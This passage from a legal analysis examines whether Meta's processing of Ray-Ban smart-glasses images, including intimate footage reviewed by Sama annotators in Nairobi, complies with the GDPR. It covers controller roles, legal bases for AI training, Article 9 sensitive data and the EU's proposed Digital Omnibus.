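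EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban, is another company behind the glasses. Sunglass Hut, which belongs to the group, says that EssilorLuxottica's privacy policy also identifies Meta as the controller. EssilorLuxottica still has its own legal obligations, but nothing public suggests that it decided to send images to annotators.

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever actually makes the decisions about the data, even if a policy names someone else. An assessor should therefore find out who commissioned the labelling and chose the images. If Meta's Irish company made those decisions and Meta Platforms, Inc. in California carried out the work, the California company may be a processor and Sama its sub-processor. If the Irish company hired Sama directly, Sama may be a processor rather than a sub-processor. If the California company decided to use European images for training,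 it may be a controller itself. The contract would show which company hired Sama, and internal approvals should show who made the decision.

Sama's role also depends on its conduct. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) say that authorities should assess the roles of companies that help to build AI training sets case by case. A contractor that draws boxes to a client's specification looks like a processor. Under Article 28(10), it would become a controller if it kept clips to train its own product. No one has accused Sama of this. The individual annotators are neither controllers nor processors, since they work under their employer's authority.

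### What the contract with Sama had to contain

Article 28 required Meta's written contract with Sama to describe the processing, its duration, the types of data and the categories of people concerned. If the contract mentioned only pictures of household objects and not the people around them, it would misdescribe the work the annotators reported.

The contract also had to contain these terms:

- Sama acts only on documented instructions, including for transfers abroad, and tells Meta at once if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law.
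- Everyone allowed to handle the data has a duty of confidentiality.
- Sama takes the security measures that Article 32 requires.
- Sama hires another processor only with Meta's written authorisation, imposes the same data protection duties on it, and remains liable to Meta for its failures.
- Sama helps Meta to answer people's requests, deal with security breaches and assess risks.
- When the work ends, Sama deletes or returns the data, as Meta chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them.
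- Sama gives Meta the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allows audits and inspections.

The labelling instructions may be the most revealing of these documents, because they should show what annotators had to do when a naked person appeared. An instruction to stop, report the clip and remove it from the queue would support Meta's claim that it tried to protect people. Without such a step, workers would have had little choice but to label the clip or risk trouble with a supervisor.

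Sama's non-disclosure agreements, which The Next Web reported, do not prove that the company met Article 28's confidentiality requirement. That requirement is meant to protect the people in the footage. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement may mainly protect a client's business secrets, although one document can do both. A worker who describes a type of clip to a journalist but identifies no one may break the agreement without revealing personal data.

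The deletion duty began to matter when Meta ended the contract in April 2026. Meta should have a record of what Sama still held and when Sama deleted or returned it. Meta should also be able to produce any audit behind its statement that Sama did not meet its standards. An audit from before the scandal would raise the question of why the work continued. If Meta had never audited Sama, it would have to explain how it knew the safeguards worked.

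Hiring a processor does not relieve Meta of liability. Under Article 82, people can seek compensation from a controller involved in unlawful processing that harmed them. They can claim against a processor only if it breached its own duties under the GDPR or went outside the controller's lawful instructions.

### Security, design and the assessment before launch

Article 32 applies directly to both companies, regardless of their contract. They must match their security to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Measures can include encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes) and regular tests of whether the safeguards work. For the Nairobi work, that means limiting who could open a clip, logging who did, and testing the blurring on footage from dim rooms, where workers said it failed. Occasional failures do not prove a breach of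 Article 32, but a failure rate that Meta knew about and did not fix would be much stronger evidence.

Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into its systems, both when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. By default, the controller may process only the data each purpose requires, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and how many people have access. Meta could have deleted pictures once the assistant had answered, left human review off until the wearer agreed to it, or masked whole bodies before showing a clip to anyone. Software can detect a human body without recognising the plant beside it. Cropping a picture to the plant does require software that can find plants, so Meta might fairly argue that it needs annotators to train the software for that task.

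According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB's design proposals include lights visible in many conditions, a shutter sound, spoken commands, opt-in phone alerts and frames that are easier to tell from ordinary glasses. The board wants these warnings to be impossible or difficult to disable. They would help bystanders object in time, but would not protect people whose pictures are already in a review queue.

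Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. The controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the authority before processing starts. Under European authorities' 2017 guidelines, processing that shows two of nine warning signs generally needs an assessment. New technology and large-scale processing are two of those signs, so Meta very probably needed an assessment.

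By the time visual queries reached Sweden, the assistant could already infer when to use the camera, so an adequate assessment should have covered accidental pictures from the first day there, as well as human review if Meta planned it. The EDPB (2026) adopted a common template for such assessments in March 2026, subject to consultation. The template came too late for the Swedish launch, but the duty to carry out an assessment was much older.

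Italy's data protection authority has penalised failures of this kind. According to Europrivacy, it fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million in September 2026 for failings including a missing impact assessment and inadequate security. In a decision dated June 2026, it fined the telecoms company Wind Tre €16.7 million, partly because of weak controls over its sales partners. The Wind Tre decision is a useful comparison because the authority held the company responsible for processing across a complicated network of outside firms, though neither case involved AI annotation.

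### The documents that could prove compliance

| Document | What it could establish | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies and terms | Which company Meta presents as controller | Yes |
| Contract with Sama | Which Meta company hired it, for what data and on what terms | No |
| Labelling instructions | What annotators had to do with intimate images | No |
| Impact assessment and its revisions | Which risks Meta had identified before launch | No |
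| Tests of the blurring | How often it failed, and what Meta did about it | No |
| Checks and audits of Sama | Whether Meta verified the safeguards | No |
| Access logs and deletion records | Who saw a clip and whether any copies remain | No |

The GDPR does not generally require companies to publish these documents, so their absence from Meta's website does not prove a violation. But Meta would be violating the GDPR if it could not produce a contract or a required impact assessment when an authority asked for it, even if no pictures from Sweden ever reached Nairobi.

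### Responsibility in the Malmö example

In the invented example, the wearer asks about a plant in the couple's own bedroom and shows the picture to nobody. The household exemption almost certainly applies, because the question resembles the EDPB's example of private translation and the camera covers no public space, so the dispute over Ryneš does not arise. Hamburg's data protection authority might disagree if the wearer had allowed AI training, but the wearer could not separately switch off human review of the picture.

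The partner could still have a claim under other laws. IMY warns that secretly filming someone inside a home without consent can be a crime in Sweden. A wearer who did not realise the question would trigger the camera would probably lack the necessary intent.

Meta is the controller from the upload onwards, and probably from the capture, because its software took the picture in response to a spoken question. Meta had to decide whether to keep the picture after naming the plant, whether a human reviewer needed to see it, and whether the reviewer needed to see the partner's body. The wearer had no part in these decisions. Sama is a processor as long as its reviewer draws the box on Meta's instructions and Sama doesn't use the image for anything else.

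Meta's best defence would be an impact assessment from before the Swedish launch that identified the risk of such a picture, and tests showing that its filter normally removed bodies as well as faces. Meta would also need a contract and instructions requiring the reviewer to reject the picture. If the filter was designed to blur only faces and number plates, the partner's exposure was a foreseeable result of Meta's design, and Sama could have followed every instruction without preventing it.

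## Whether Meta may use wearers' recordings to train AI

As the controller, Meta needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses a wearer's recordings for. These recordings are the wearer's personal data even when the wearer is out of shot, because Meta can link a visual query to an account, the voice is the wearer's own, and a picture of a bedroom reveals something about the person who sleeps there.

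Meta has at least three purposes for using a recording. It answers the wearer's question, which is what the wearer wanted. It may then ask someone to rate the answer, to find out how well the assistant works. It may also have an annotator label the picture so that a model can learn from it. Meta's Data Act disclosure similarly lists performing its services separately from providing and improving its products.

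For a visual query, the likeliest results are these:

| Purpose | Consent | Contract | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | Possible | Yes | Possible, but Meta hardly needs it |
| Having a person rate the answer | Not without a separate choice | Probably not | Arguable |
| Training a model on the picture | Not without a separate choice | No | Arguable for a harmless picture, weak for a private one |

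Meta might try to avoid the question by arguing that training is a compatible reuse of pictures it had already collected lawfully. Article 6(4) allows some reuse, depending on the link between the original and new purposes, the context, the nature of the data, the consequences and the safeguards. But if Meta planned from the start to train on these pictures, training was one of its original purposes, and Meta needed a legal basis for it when the glasses took them. If the plan came later, Meta would face the same difficulties as under the balancing test for legitimate interests, because the factors in Article 6(4) largely repeat that test.

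### Consent

Valid consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action, and the controller must be able to prove that they did.

Accepting terms of service that mention human review falls short of this. Article 7 requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters in the same document. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the passage in Meta's terms that allows the company to review people's interactions with its AI, in a review that "can be automated or manual". A careful reader would learn that a person might see their messages, but not that a contractor might look at a picture of their bedroom. They also can't refuse this part while accepting the rest of the terms.

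The consent is also not freely given, because wearers have no separate choice. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that users must be free to refuse processing that the contract does not require, without giving up the whole service. A wearer who objects to human review of pictures can only turn off Meta AI, which is much of the reason for buying the glasses.

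Meta cannot rely on default settings for consent either. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about the lottery website Planet49, that a pre-ticked box is not consent. If the camera default described in Meta's April 2025 email also applied in Europe, wearers did not consent by leaving it unchanged.

Meta has a better case for voice recordings, because Europeans can choose whether Meta stores them for product improvement. That choice could be valid consent if the screen explained the purpose and mentioned the reviewers, but the consent would cover only the sound. Offering the choice also does not prove that Meta relies on consent, because a company can offer one as a safeguard while relying on legitimate interests.

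According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open?*, noyb thinks companies should need explicit consent to train AI on people's data. The GDPR does not require this for ordinary personal data, since it ranks none of the six legal bases above the others. Without valid consent, Meta can still try to rely on another basis.

### Contract

Meta can process data when necessary to perform its contract with the wearer. In the same 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the service, and that a mention in the contract is not enough.

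Answering a wearer's question about what they see easily passes this test, because Meta AI cannot name a plant without analysing a picture of it. But once the wearer has the answer, Meta has done what it promised. Labelling the picture helps Meta AI answer later questions, mostly from other people.

The EDPB rejected contract as a general basis for improving a service in its 2019 guidelines on online services. Meta could argue that customers pay for an assistant that keeps getting better, and that nobody can improve an assistant without checking its answers. But this is true of almost every digital product, so if the argument succeeded, the necessity test would exclude very little. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million in total for relying on contract to justify personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

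Meta's contract with the wearer could be a legal basis for human review in one narrow situation, when the wearer reports a wrong answer and asks Meta to look into it, because an employee may then need to see the picture. That would not justify sending the same picture to a queue for AI training.

### The basis that Meta claims

In notices to European Facebook and Instagram users in 2024, Meta said it would rely on "the legal basis called legitimate interests" to develop and improve its AI. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) confirms that Meta prepared a legitimate interest assessment before it began training in Europe on 27 May 2025.

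Those documents concerned social media. Meta's wearables text for Europe does not mention training on pictures and so gives no legal basis for it. Legitimate interests is the most likely basis, because Meta chose it for social media and the other two are weak, but an assessor should get Meta to confirm this in writing. Article 13 requires a controller to tell people the purpose and the legal basis when it collects their data, and to name the interest if it relies on legitimate interests. If Meta trained on European wearers' pictures without telling them these things, it broke Article 13 even if its interest was a good one.

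The year 2026 in Sunglass Hut's answers is very probably a misprint for 2025. Those answers and the Irish statement both connect the start of training with notifications to Facebook and Instagram users, and they give the same day and month.

### The three-step test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* explains how authorities should apply the legitimate interests basis to AI models. The board adopted it on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, which was then examining Meta's training plans. It sets out general criteria and does not decide whether any particular company complied.

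The controller must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Meta should pass this step, since the board's examples of such interests include developing a conversational agent to assist users. Its case would be stronger, though, if it described its interest as teaching an assistant to recognise household objects rather than as improving "AI at Meta", which could cover nearly anything the company might build.

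The second step is to check that the processing is necessary, which means that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive way would achieve it. The EDPB tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data, and says that using personal data is unnecessary if the company can reach its goal with a model that involves none.

Meta could instead crop pictures, remove those taken in bedrooms and bathrooms, or pay people to record everyday scenes. The last option is practical on a fairly large scale. In 2021, Facebook's AI researchers and a group of universities released Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,000 hours of first-person video recorded by volunteers.

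Meta's best reply is that volunteers ask different questions from customers. Volunteers' footage also contains few of the badly framed, badly lit pictures that confuse the assistant, and it may not represent Swedish homes, plants or road signs. Sunglass Hut makes a similar argument to its staff, saying the product should improve with a model trained on information that reflects Europe's languages, geography and cultural references. This is a reasonable argument for using some customers' pictures, but a less convincing one for keeping whole pictures or including those taken in bedrooms.

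The result may depend on how good an alternative has to be. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a 2008 case about a German register of foreigners, an Advocate General advising the Court of Justice thought the alternative only had to "perform adequately". Using paid volunteers might meet the Advocate General's standard but not the EDPB's. Cropping would probably meet both for a task like labelling a plant, as long as the software can find the plant.

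The last step weighs Meta's interest against the wearer's interests and rights. The EDPB's factors include the nature of the data, the context, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB also warns that using highly private information, such as financial data, can seriously affect people even when the GDPR does not class it as special-category data. This warning applies to the bank cards that annotators described.

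An authority could also cite the Court of Justice's doubts about "product improvement" in the 2023 case. The court doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it, though it did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest. Meta could distinguish the case because it was about combining people's activity across many websites and apps, whereas a wearer knows that they are talking to Meta AI. But the glasses can record people in private places such as bedrooms, which few of the websites in that case could do.

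Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. If the principle of data minimisation already obliged Meta to blur faces before showing pictures to annotators, Meta cannot count the blurring as an extra safeguard. The EDPB's examples of extra safeguards include a delay between collecting data and training on them, so that people have time to object, and an opt-out that people can use without giving reasons.

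Even without that extra measure, anyone can object under Article 21, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. Meta must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims. Wearers have no switch for human review of pictures, but Meta could handle objections through a form. An assessor should submit an objection for a test account and check whether its pictures still enter the review queue.

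### What Meta won in May 2025

Meta can cite two favourable outcomes from the week before it began training on European data. The Irish authority issued its statement on 21 May 2025, and two days later the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

According to the Data Protection Commission, Meta first presented its plan in March 2024 and paused it that June after the commission raised concerns. After the EDPB's opinion, Meta returned with a revised plan that included a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, filtering of the training data and the removal of identifying details. The commission asked Meta for a report, due in October 2025, on how well these measures worked, and said it would continue to assess compliance.

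The statement covers public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram and says that private posts are "not in scope". It does not mention glasses. A picture that a wearer sends to an assistant is more like a private message than a public post. Changing a post's audience setting, one remedy the authority recommended, would not protect such a picture.

The Cologne case began when the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction. The court rejected the application after the brief examination that such proceedings allow. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, that training requires large amounts of data, and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. It found that Meta's interest prevailed because Meta planned to use only public data, which search engines could also find. Users could object or make their posts private, and the training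 data would not contain direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

An authority that follows the Cologne court would probably accept Meta's interest and might be lenient about necessity. But most of the court's reasons for finding in Meta's favour at the last step do not apply to the glasses. Nobody can find a visual query with a search engine, wearers did not choose an audience for it, and it is difficult to remove identifying details from a photograph of a home without destroying much of the picture. The court also did not have to consider human review of images from inside people's homes.

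The decision does not bind the Irish authority or courts in other countries. It came in urgent proceedings, so it did not finally settle the matter in Germany either. An authority could agree with the whole decision and still find against Meta over the glasses.

### Whether wearers could expect a stranger to watch

When the glasses went on pre-order in September 2023, Meta described them as "built with privacy at their core". Gioino reports that the American lawsuit relies on another slogan, "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Meta responded to the Swedish investigation by pointing out that its privacy policy discloses the use of contractors.

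Brian Hall, an American privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, expected that the policy would contain no explicit promise that people will not look at the material, so he thought Meta's legal liability was uncertain. That may be a sensible way to approach an American deception claim. But Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR require Meta to give people the relevant information in a concise, clear and easily accessible form, so a policy that doesn't say whether people look at the material is a problem for Meta rather than a defence.

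Stephenson Harwood warns companies that regulators are unlikely to accept a disclosure of human review as transparent if it appears only deep in lengthy terms. Similarly, the EDPB says that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy, or even meeting all the GDPR's information requirements, does not by itself show that people could reasonably expect the training.

In the section on virtual reality headsets in its March 2026 policy for Iceland, Meta says plainly that it may analyse voice interactions using "human review and machine processes", depending on the user's settings. A similar sentence about pictures from the glasses would have told wearers what they needed to know.

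What customers hear in a shop may influence them more than the policy does. In a document for its staff, Sunglass Hut supplies the line that photos and videos are stored on the device and are "private to the user". That is true of ordinary photos but not of pictures sent with a question to Meta AI, which contractors sometimes review, as the document later explains. Sunglass Hut also advises staff to acknowledge a customer's concern and then shift the conversation to photo privacy and the recording light. A customer could easily leave believing that the reassurance covered everything the camera records.

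Meta can still fairly argue that wearers could expect people to review their recordings. People know that a talking assistant runs on a company's servers, and since the Siri scandal in 2019 the press has often reported that contractors listen to recordings. A wearer who followed that news might suspect that contractors also look at pictures. But most people who ask the glasses to name a plant expect software to identify it. They might accept that an engineer occasionally checks an error without imagining that someone in Nairobi will draw boxes around the furniture in pictures of their bedroom. It is hard to see how most wearers could have expected this for pictures taken before the Swedish investigation. Wearers who have since read the coverage may now expect it, though they learned of it from newspapers and not from Meta.

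### If Meta trained a model unlawfully

Deleting a wearer's picture does not necessarily undo what a model learned from it. The EDPB says authorities can fine a company or order it to erase part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. Any such order must be proportionate. An authority may consider whether retraining the model would be enough, how many people's data the company used and how serious the violation was.

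It matters whether the finished model still contains personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data it was trained on, or obtain that data by querying the model, is insignificant. A small model trained to draw boxes around flower pots might meet this standard. A large model that describes scenes and generates images would need much more testing, because such models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

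If a model trained unlawfully is anonymous, the board considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later operation and that the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful. The company can still face a fine for the training. Meta therefore has a reason to test its models for memorised pictures and keep the results. A wearer who proves a violation might also get the original picture deleted while Meta goes on using the model.

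### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Three of the proposals are relevant to the glasses. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. Pseudonymised data would no longer be personal data for an organisation that cannot re-identify the person. The package would also create an exception for some sensitive data that end up in AI training.

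The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, opposed the new provision on AI and legitimate interests in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A compromise text of 21 May deleted both that provision and the new definition of personal data, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October, the governments agreed a negotiating position that kept the existing definition but restored a provision on AI training, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), dated the same day.

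Opinions differ on what that provision would do. In *AI* (2026), noyb says it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the provision more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground and requiring companies to maintain appropriate safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the legal basis would remain Article 6, with a right to object. According to noyb, that right adds nothing because people already have it. If noyb has read the text correctly, Meta would no longer have to win the balancing test, the weakest part of its case for the glasses.

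The reports also differ on Germany. noyb says the Council approved the AI provision with German support, whereas Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany may have supported the AI provision but opposed the position as a whole, since Rudl attributes its dissatisfaction mainly to the rules on cookies.

The Council also denied Sama a possible defence by keeping the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's version, Sama might have argued that a picture with a blurred face was not personal data for the company because its annotators could not identify anyone. Existing law already allows some room for that argument. Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* reproduces the board's announcement of draft guidelines from July 2026, in which the board accepts that data can be anonymous for one organisation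 and personal for another. Meta would gain little from either version because it can link the picture to the wearer's account.

The Council's text keeps the sensitive-data proposal in some form. White reports that the text contains new safeguards under which companies could use such data to train AI.

None of this is law yet. Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. It has many amendments to consider, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy. The glasses have already come up in the debate. In March, CW Pakistan reported that members of Parliament had urged the Commission to review whether the package could weaken existing privacy protections. Even if the new rule passes in 2027, an authority would normally judge pictures from January 2026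 by the law in force that month.

### The legal basis in the Malmö example

If the wearer in the invented example accepted Meta's terms during setup, turned on Meta AI and left the storage of voice recordings off, Meta could rely on contract to receive the picture of the windowsill and name the plant.

Meta could not rely on contract as its legal basis for showing the picture to a reviewer some days later, because the wearer already had the answer by then. The wearer did not consent either, since Meta never asked separately about human review. The wearer had declined to have voice recordings stored, which suggests they would have refused human review too.

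The remaining possible legal basis is legitimate interests. Meta has a real interest in teaching its assistant to recognise plants, and a customer's picture of a plant on a badly lit windowsill may be more useful for this than a professional photograph. But the reviewer only needed to see the plant. The rest of the picture showed the wearer's bedroom in the evening, and nothing Meta had told the wearer was likely to make them expect a stranger to see it. Considering the wearer's data alone, Meta would probably fail the balancing test, and perhaps the necessity test that comes before it.

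Meta would have a much better case if the wearer had asked the same question in a garden centre. The picture would reveal little about the wearer, and letting a reviewer see it would do no obvious harm. Meta would still have to tell the wearer about the training and let them object to it. A rule that kept pictures taken in homes out of the review queue would therefore remove much of the legal risk, if Meta's software could reliably recognise a home.

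To defend its use of the bedroom picture, Meta would need an assessment from before January 2026 that dealt specifically with images from the glasses, and a notice telling the wearer that people might review them. It would also need to show that an objection would have kept the picture out of the queue. If Meta could produce only its assessment for public Facebook and Instagram posts, that would suggest it never weighed the wearer's interests in the picture.

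## Nudity, sex and other sensitive content

If footage contains special-category data, Meta needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis. Neither a contract nor legitimate interests is among the exceptions, so the arguments that might justify training on a picture from a garden centre would not justify training on a clip of two people having sex.

The list in Article 9 is closed. According to Mondaq's *Data protection judgment in case C-446/21*, it covers data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, or membership of a trade union. It also covers genetic data, biometric data for uniquely identifying someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Only some of what the Nairobi workers described is on it:

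| Content | Special-category data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People having sex | Yes | It shows their sex life directly |
| People naked or undressing | Not by itself | The context may reveal a sexual relationship or a health condition |
| Someone on the toilet | Not by itself | A stoma bag or catheter, for example, would reveal a health condition |
| Pornography on a screen | Probably, for the viewer | It suggests the viewer's sexual interests or orientation |
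| Faces | Only if software processes them to identify people | An ordinary picture of a face is not biometric data |
| Bank cards | No | Financial data are not on the list |
| Talk about protests | Often | It may reveal political opinions |
| Talk about crimes | No | Article 10 has separate restrictions for data on offences |

### Why the list includes sex life but not nudity

Most items on the list are facts that employers, officials or neighbours can use to discriminate against people. A 1981 Council of Europe convention already included sex life in a similar list. Someone may feel humiliated if strangers see a nude image of them, but the image does not necessarily reveal anything about their beliefs, health or relationships.

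The main danger with bank cards is fraud, which the GDPR addresses through its security rules. Fortune reported that the workers also saw "sensitive financial documents", which could reveal information in the GDPR's special categories of data. For example, a bank statement does this if it shows a payment to a fertility clinic or a trade union.

Article 9's list of sensitive data is a poor guide to how much a picture can hurt someone. Many people would rather have a stranger in Nairobi learn which union they belong to than watch them on the toilet. Yet the article's stricter rule covers union membership and does not necessarily cover footage of someone on the toilet. The harm from such footage can still be considered under Article 6, when Meta's interests are weighed against those of the person filmed.

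The list covers faces only as biometric data. Under recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Blurring software can find a face without identifying anyone. Comparing faces to work out which pictures show the same person comes much closer to identification, so the face-grouping tables found in Meta's app could matter.

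### How broadly the Court of Justice reads the list

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner, which is not sensitive in itself but can reveal the person's sexual orientation.

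Article 9 could be read more narrowly, because it refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" sex life, which suggests a more direct link. The CJEU acknowledged the difference but decided that excluding data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly would be inconsistent with the rest of the GDPR and with its aim of strong protection.

A year later, in the case between Meta and the German competition authority, the CJEU added that Article 9 applies whether the information concerns the user or someone else, whether or not it is correct, and even if the company was not trying to obtain anything sensitive. Former Meta employees told the Swedish reporters that Meta is not supposed to train on sensitive data. Even if that was the policy, Article 9 still applies to such data.

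The same judgment supports treating pornography on a wearer's screen as sensitive. The CJEU accepted that visiting a website can reveal special-category data even if the visitor enters no information. A picture of the screen can reveal as much as a record of the visit.

Taken literally, this approach covers a great deal. A photo of a couple holding hands suggests their sexual orientation, and a man in a wheelchair probably has a health condition. The EDPB's 2019 guidelines on video devices avoid this result by treating footage of someone in a wheelchair as special-category data only if the controller processes it to deduce such data. Meta could rely on this for ordinary pictures, since an annotator who draws a box around a plant deduces nothing about the people nearby. But the guidelines are older than both judgments, and their test, which is based on the controller's purpose, is hard to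 reconcile with the court's statement that the purpose is irrelevant. An authority might instead ask how readily the picture reveals the sensitive fact. That test would cover a sex clip and exclude most street scenes, but would leave many cases in between uncertain.

### One sensitive picture in a harmless stream

Most of what wearers send to Meta AI is presumably harmless. But in its 2023 judgment, the CJEU also held that if a company collects sensitive and harmless data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 forbids processing the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies.

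This rule is easy to apply to a single picture. The camera captures the plant and the people in the same frame, so Meta cannot defend the picture by arguing that most of it shows nothing sensitive.

It is less clear that one sex clip would make the whole review queue unlawful. Visual queries reach Meta one at a time, as separate files, and Meta can delete one without touching the others. This is a good defence of the rest of the queue, but if Meta says that it can separate sensitive pictures from harmless ones, it has to explain why it sent the sensitive ones to annotators. If it says that it cannot tell them apart, the queue looks more like the inseparable set that the court described.

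### Who could consent when two people appear

Most of Article 9's ten exceptions cover matters such as medical care, employment law and court claims. Only three might plausibly apply to the glasses.

The most plausible legal ground is explicit consent, which requires an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence about human review of intimate images. Nobody has reported that Meta showed wearers such a sentence. Meta's size could be a further difficulty. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, users can validly consent to processing by a dominant company, but its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, and the company must prove that they did.

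A clip of two people having sex contains data about the sex life of both, and each can consent only for themselves. Even a perfect consent screen would therefore cover only the wearer who used it. Meta would need to ask the partner before it received the recording, and it has no obvious way to do so. The wearer's own consent would also be doubtful for an accidental recording, because someone who does not know the camera is on has not agreed to that recording.

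Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU reads this strictly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The exception does not extend to data about anyone else. Asking Meta AI a question does not make data public in this sense. A performer in a pornographic film may have chosen to make the film public, but someone watching it at home has not made public that they are watching it.

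Meta might also argue that its training falls under the exception for scientific research. That exception requires a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the people concerned. Labelling customers' pictures to improve a commercial product would be hard to justify under it.

This is a problem even for the assistant's basic function. If a wearer asks about a plant while someone in view is having sex, no exception allows Meta to receive the picture, even if it deletes it a second later. A rule that strict would make almost any camera assistant unlawful some of the time, so Meta has reason to look for a more flexible one.

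### The argument from incidental collection

The most promising candidate comes from the case GC and Others, in which four people asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a politician's relationship with a mayor, and others to reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice through the French courts.

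The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), says that Article 9 applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google is responsible for displaying a link to a page containing sensitive material when people search for a name, but not for the material itself if the page belongs to someone else. It must check the link when the person concerned asks. The judges denied that they were creating an exemption, but in practice the ruling works rather like one. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) objects that nobody established which of the existing exceptions Google had been using.

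In July 2026 the EDPB applied this reasoning to AI in its draft guidelines on web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. It accepts that a developer who scrapes the web may collect some sensitive data despite trying not to. Article 9 then applies only within the developer's responsibilities, powers and capabilities, if four conditions are met:

1. The activity has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
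2. The developer processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, and never intentionally.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the material contains sensitive data, and so to prevent their collection.
4. The developer takes measures to prevent the spread of sensitive data.

The EDPB says those measures must include filtering out sensitive data before collecting anything and deleting whatever gets through as soon as it is identified. The developer must also test whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the model, keep monitoring what the finished system produces, and be able to prove that all these measures work.

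In IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*, a speaker named Le Grand defends the approach by saying that no safeguards can easily give "100% assurance" against collecting such data. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for acknowledging how little developers may know about what they have collected, but objects that the board's demands do not always reflect this. The text is still a draft and was open for comments until 30 October 2026. According to Europrivacy, the board stressed when announcing it that there is "no general exemption" from Article 9.

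### From scraped pages to Meta's own cameras

The draft does not settle the matter for the glasses. The EDPB limits it to data from outside sources, while noting that data protection law still applies to an organisation's own data. Pictures that customers send to Meta's assistant through the glasses very probably count as Meta's own data.

Meta could rely on the judgment itself, in which the CJEU said that a search engine must comply within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities "in the same way as any other controller". On a generous reading, the limit to a controller's responsibilities, powers and capabilities is a general principle. Meta also resembles Google in that it does not choose what wearers look at and does not want to receive pictures of their naked partners.

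Meta's position differs from Google's more than it resembles it. Google links to pages that other people have already published, whereas Meta's software operates the camera and creates a new picture. The Google ruling also relies on people finding a link and asking for its removal, but people can't search a review queue in Nairobi for footage of themselves.

The third condition may be the hardest for Meta to meet. Meta already uses automated systems to enforce its rules on nudity on Facebook and Instagram, so it would struggle to argue that it cannot detect naked people in pictures from the glasses. Such systems make mistakes, and nudity is harder to detect in a picture of a dim bedroom than in a well-lit photo. Residual data in the board's sense includes a few pictures that a nudity filter misses, but not pictures that got through because Meta had no such filter.

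The argument is much stronger for using pictures to answer questions than for using them in training. Meta cannot know what a picture shows until it arrives, and an assistant that deletes the picture after answering does not spread its contents. But Meta has had the chance to check a picture before selecting it for human review. The rule on deletion also applies to the annotators' work. If they had to label a sex clip instead of reporting it for removal, Meta kept using sensitive data after someone had identified it as sensitive.

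### Whether blurring makes a picture anonymous

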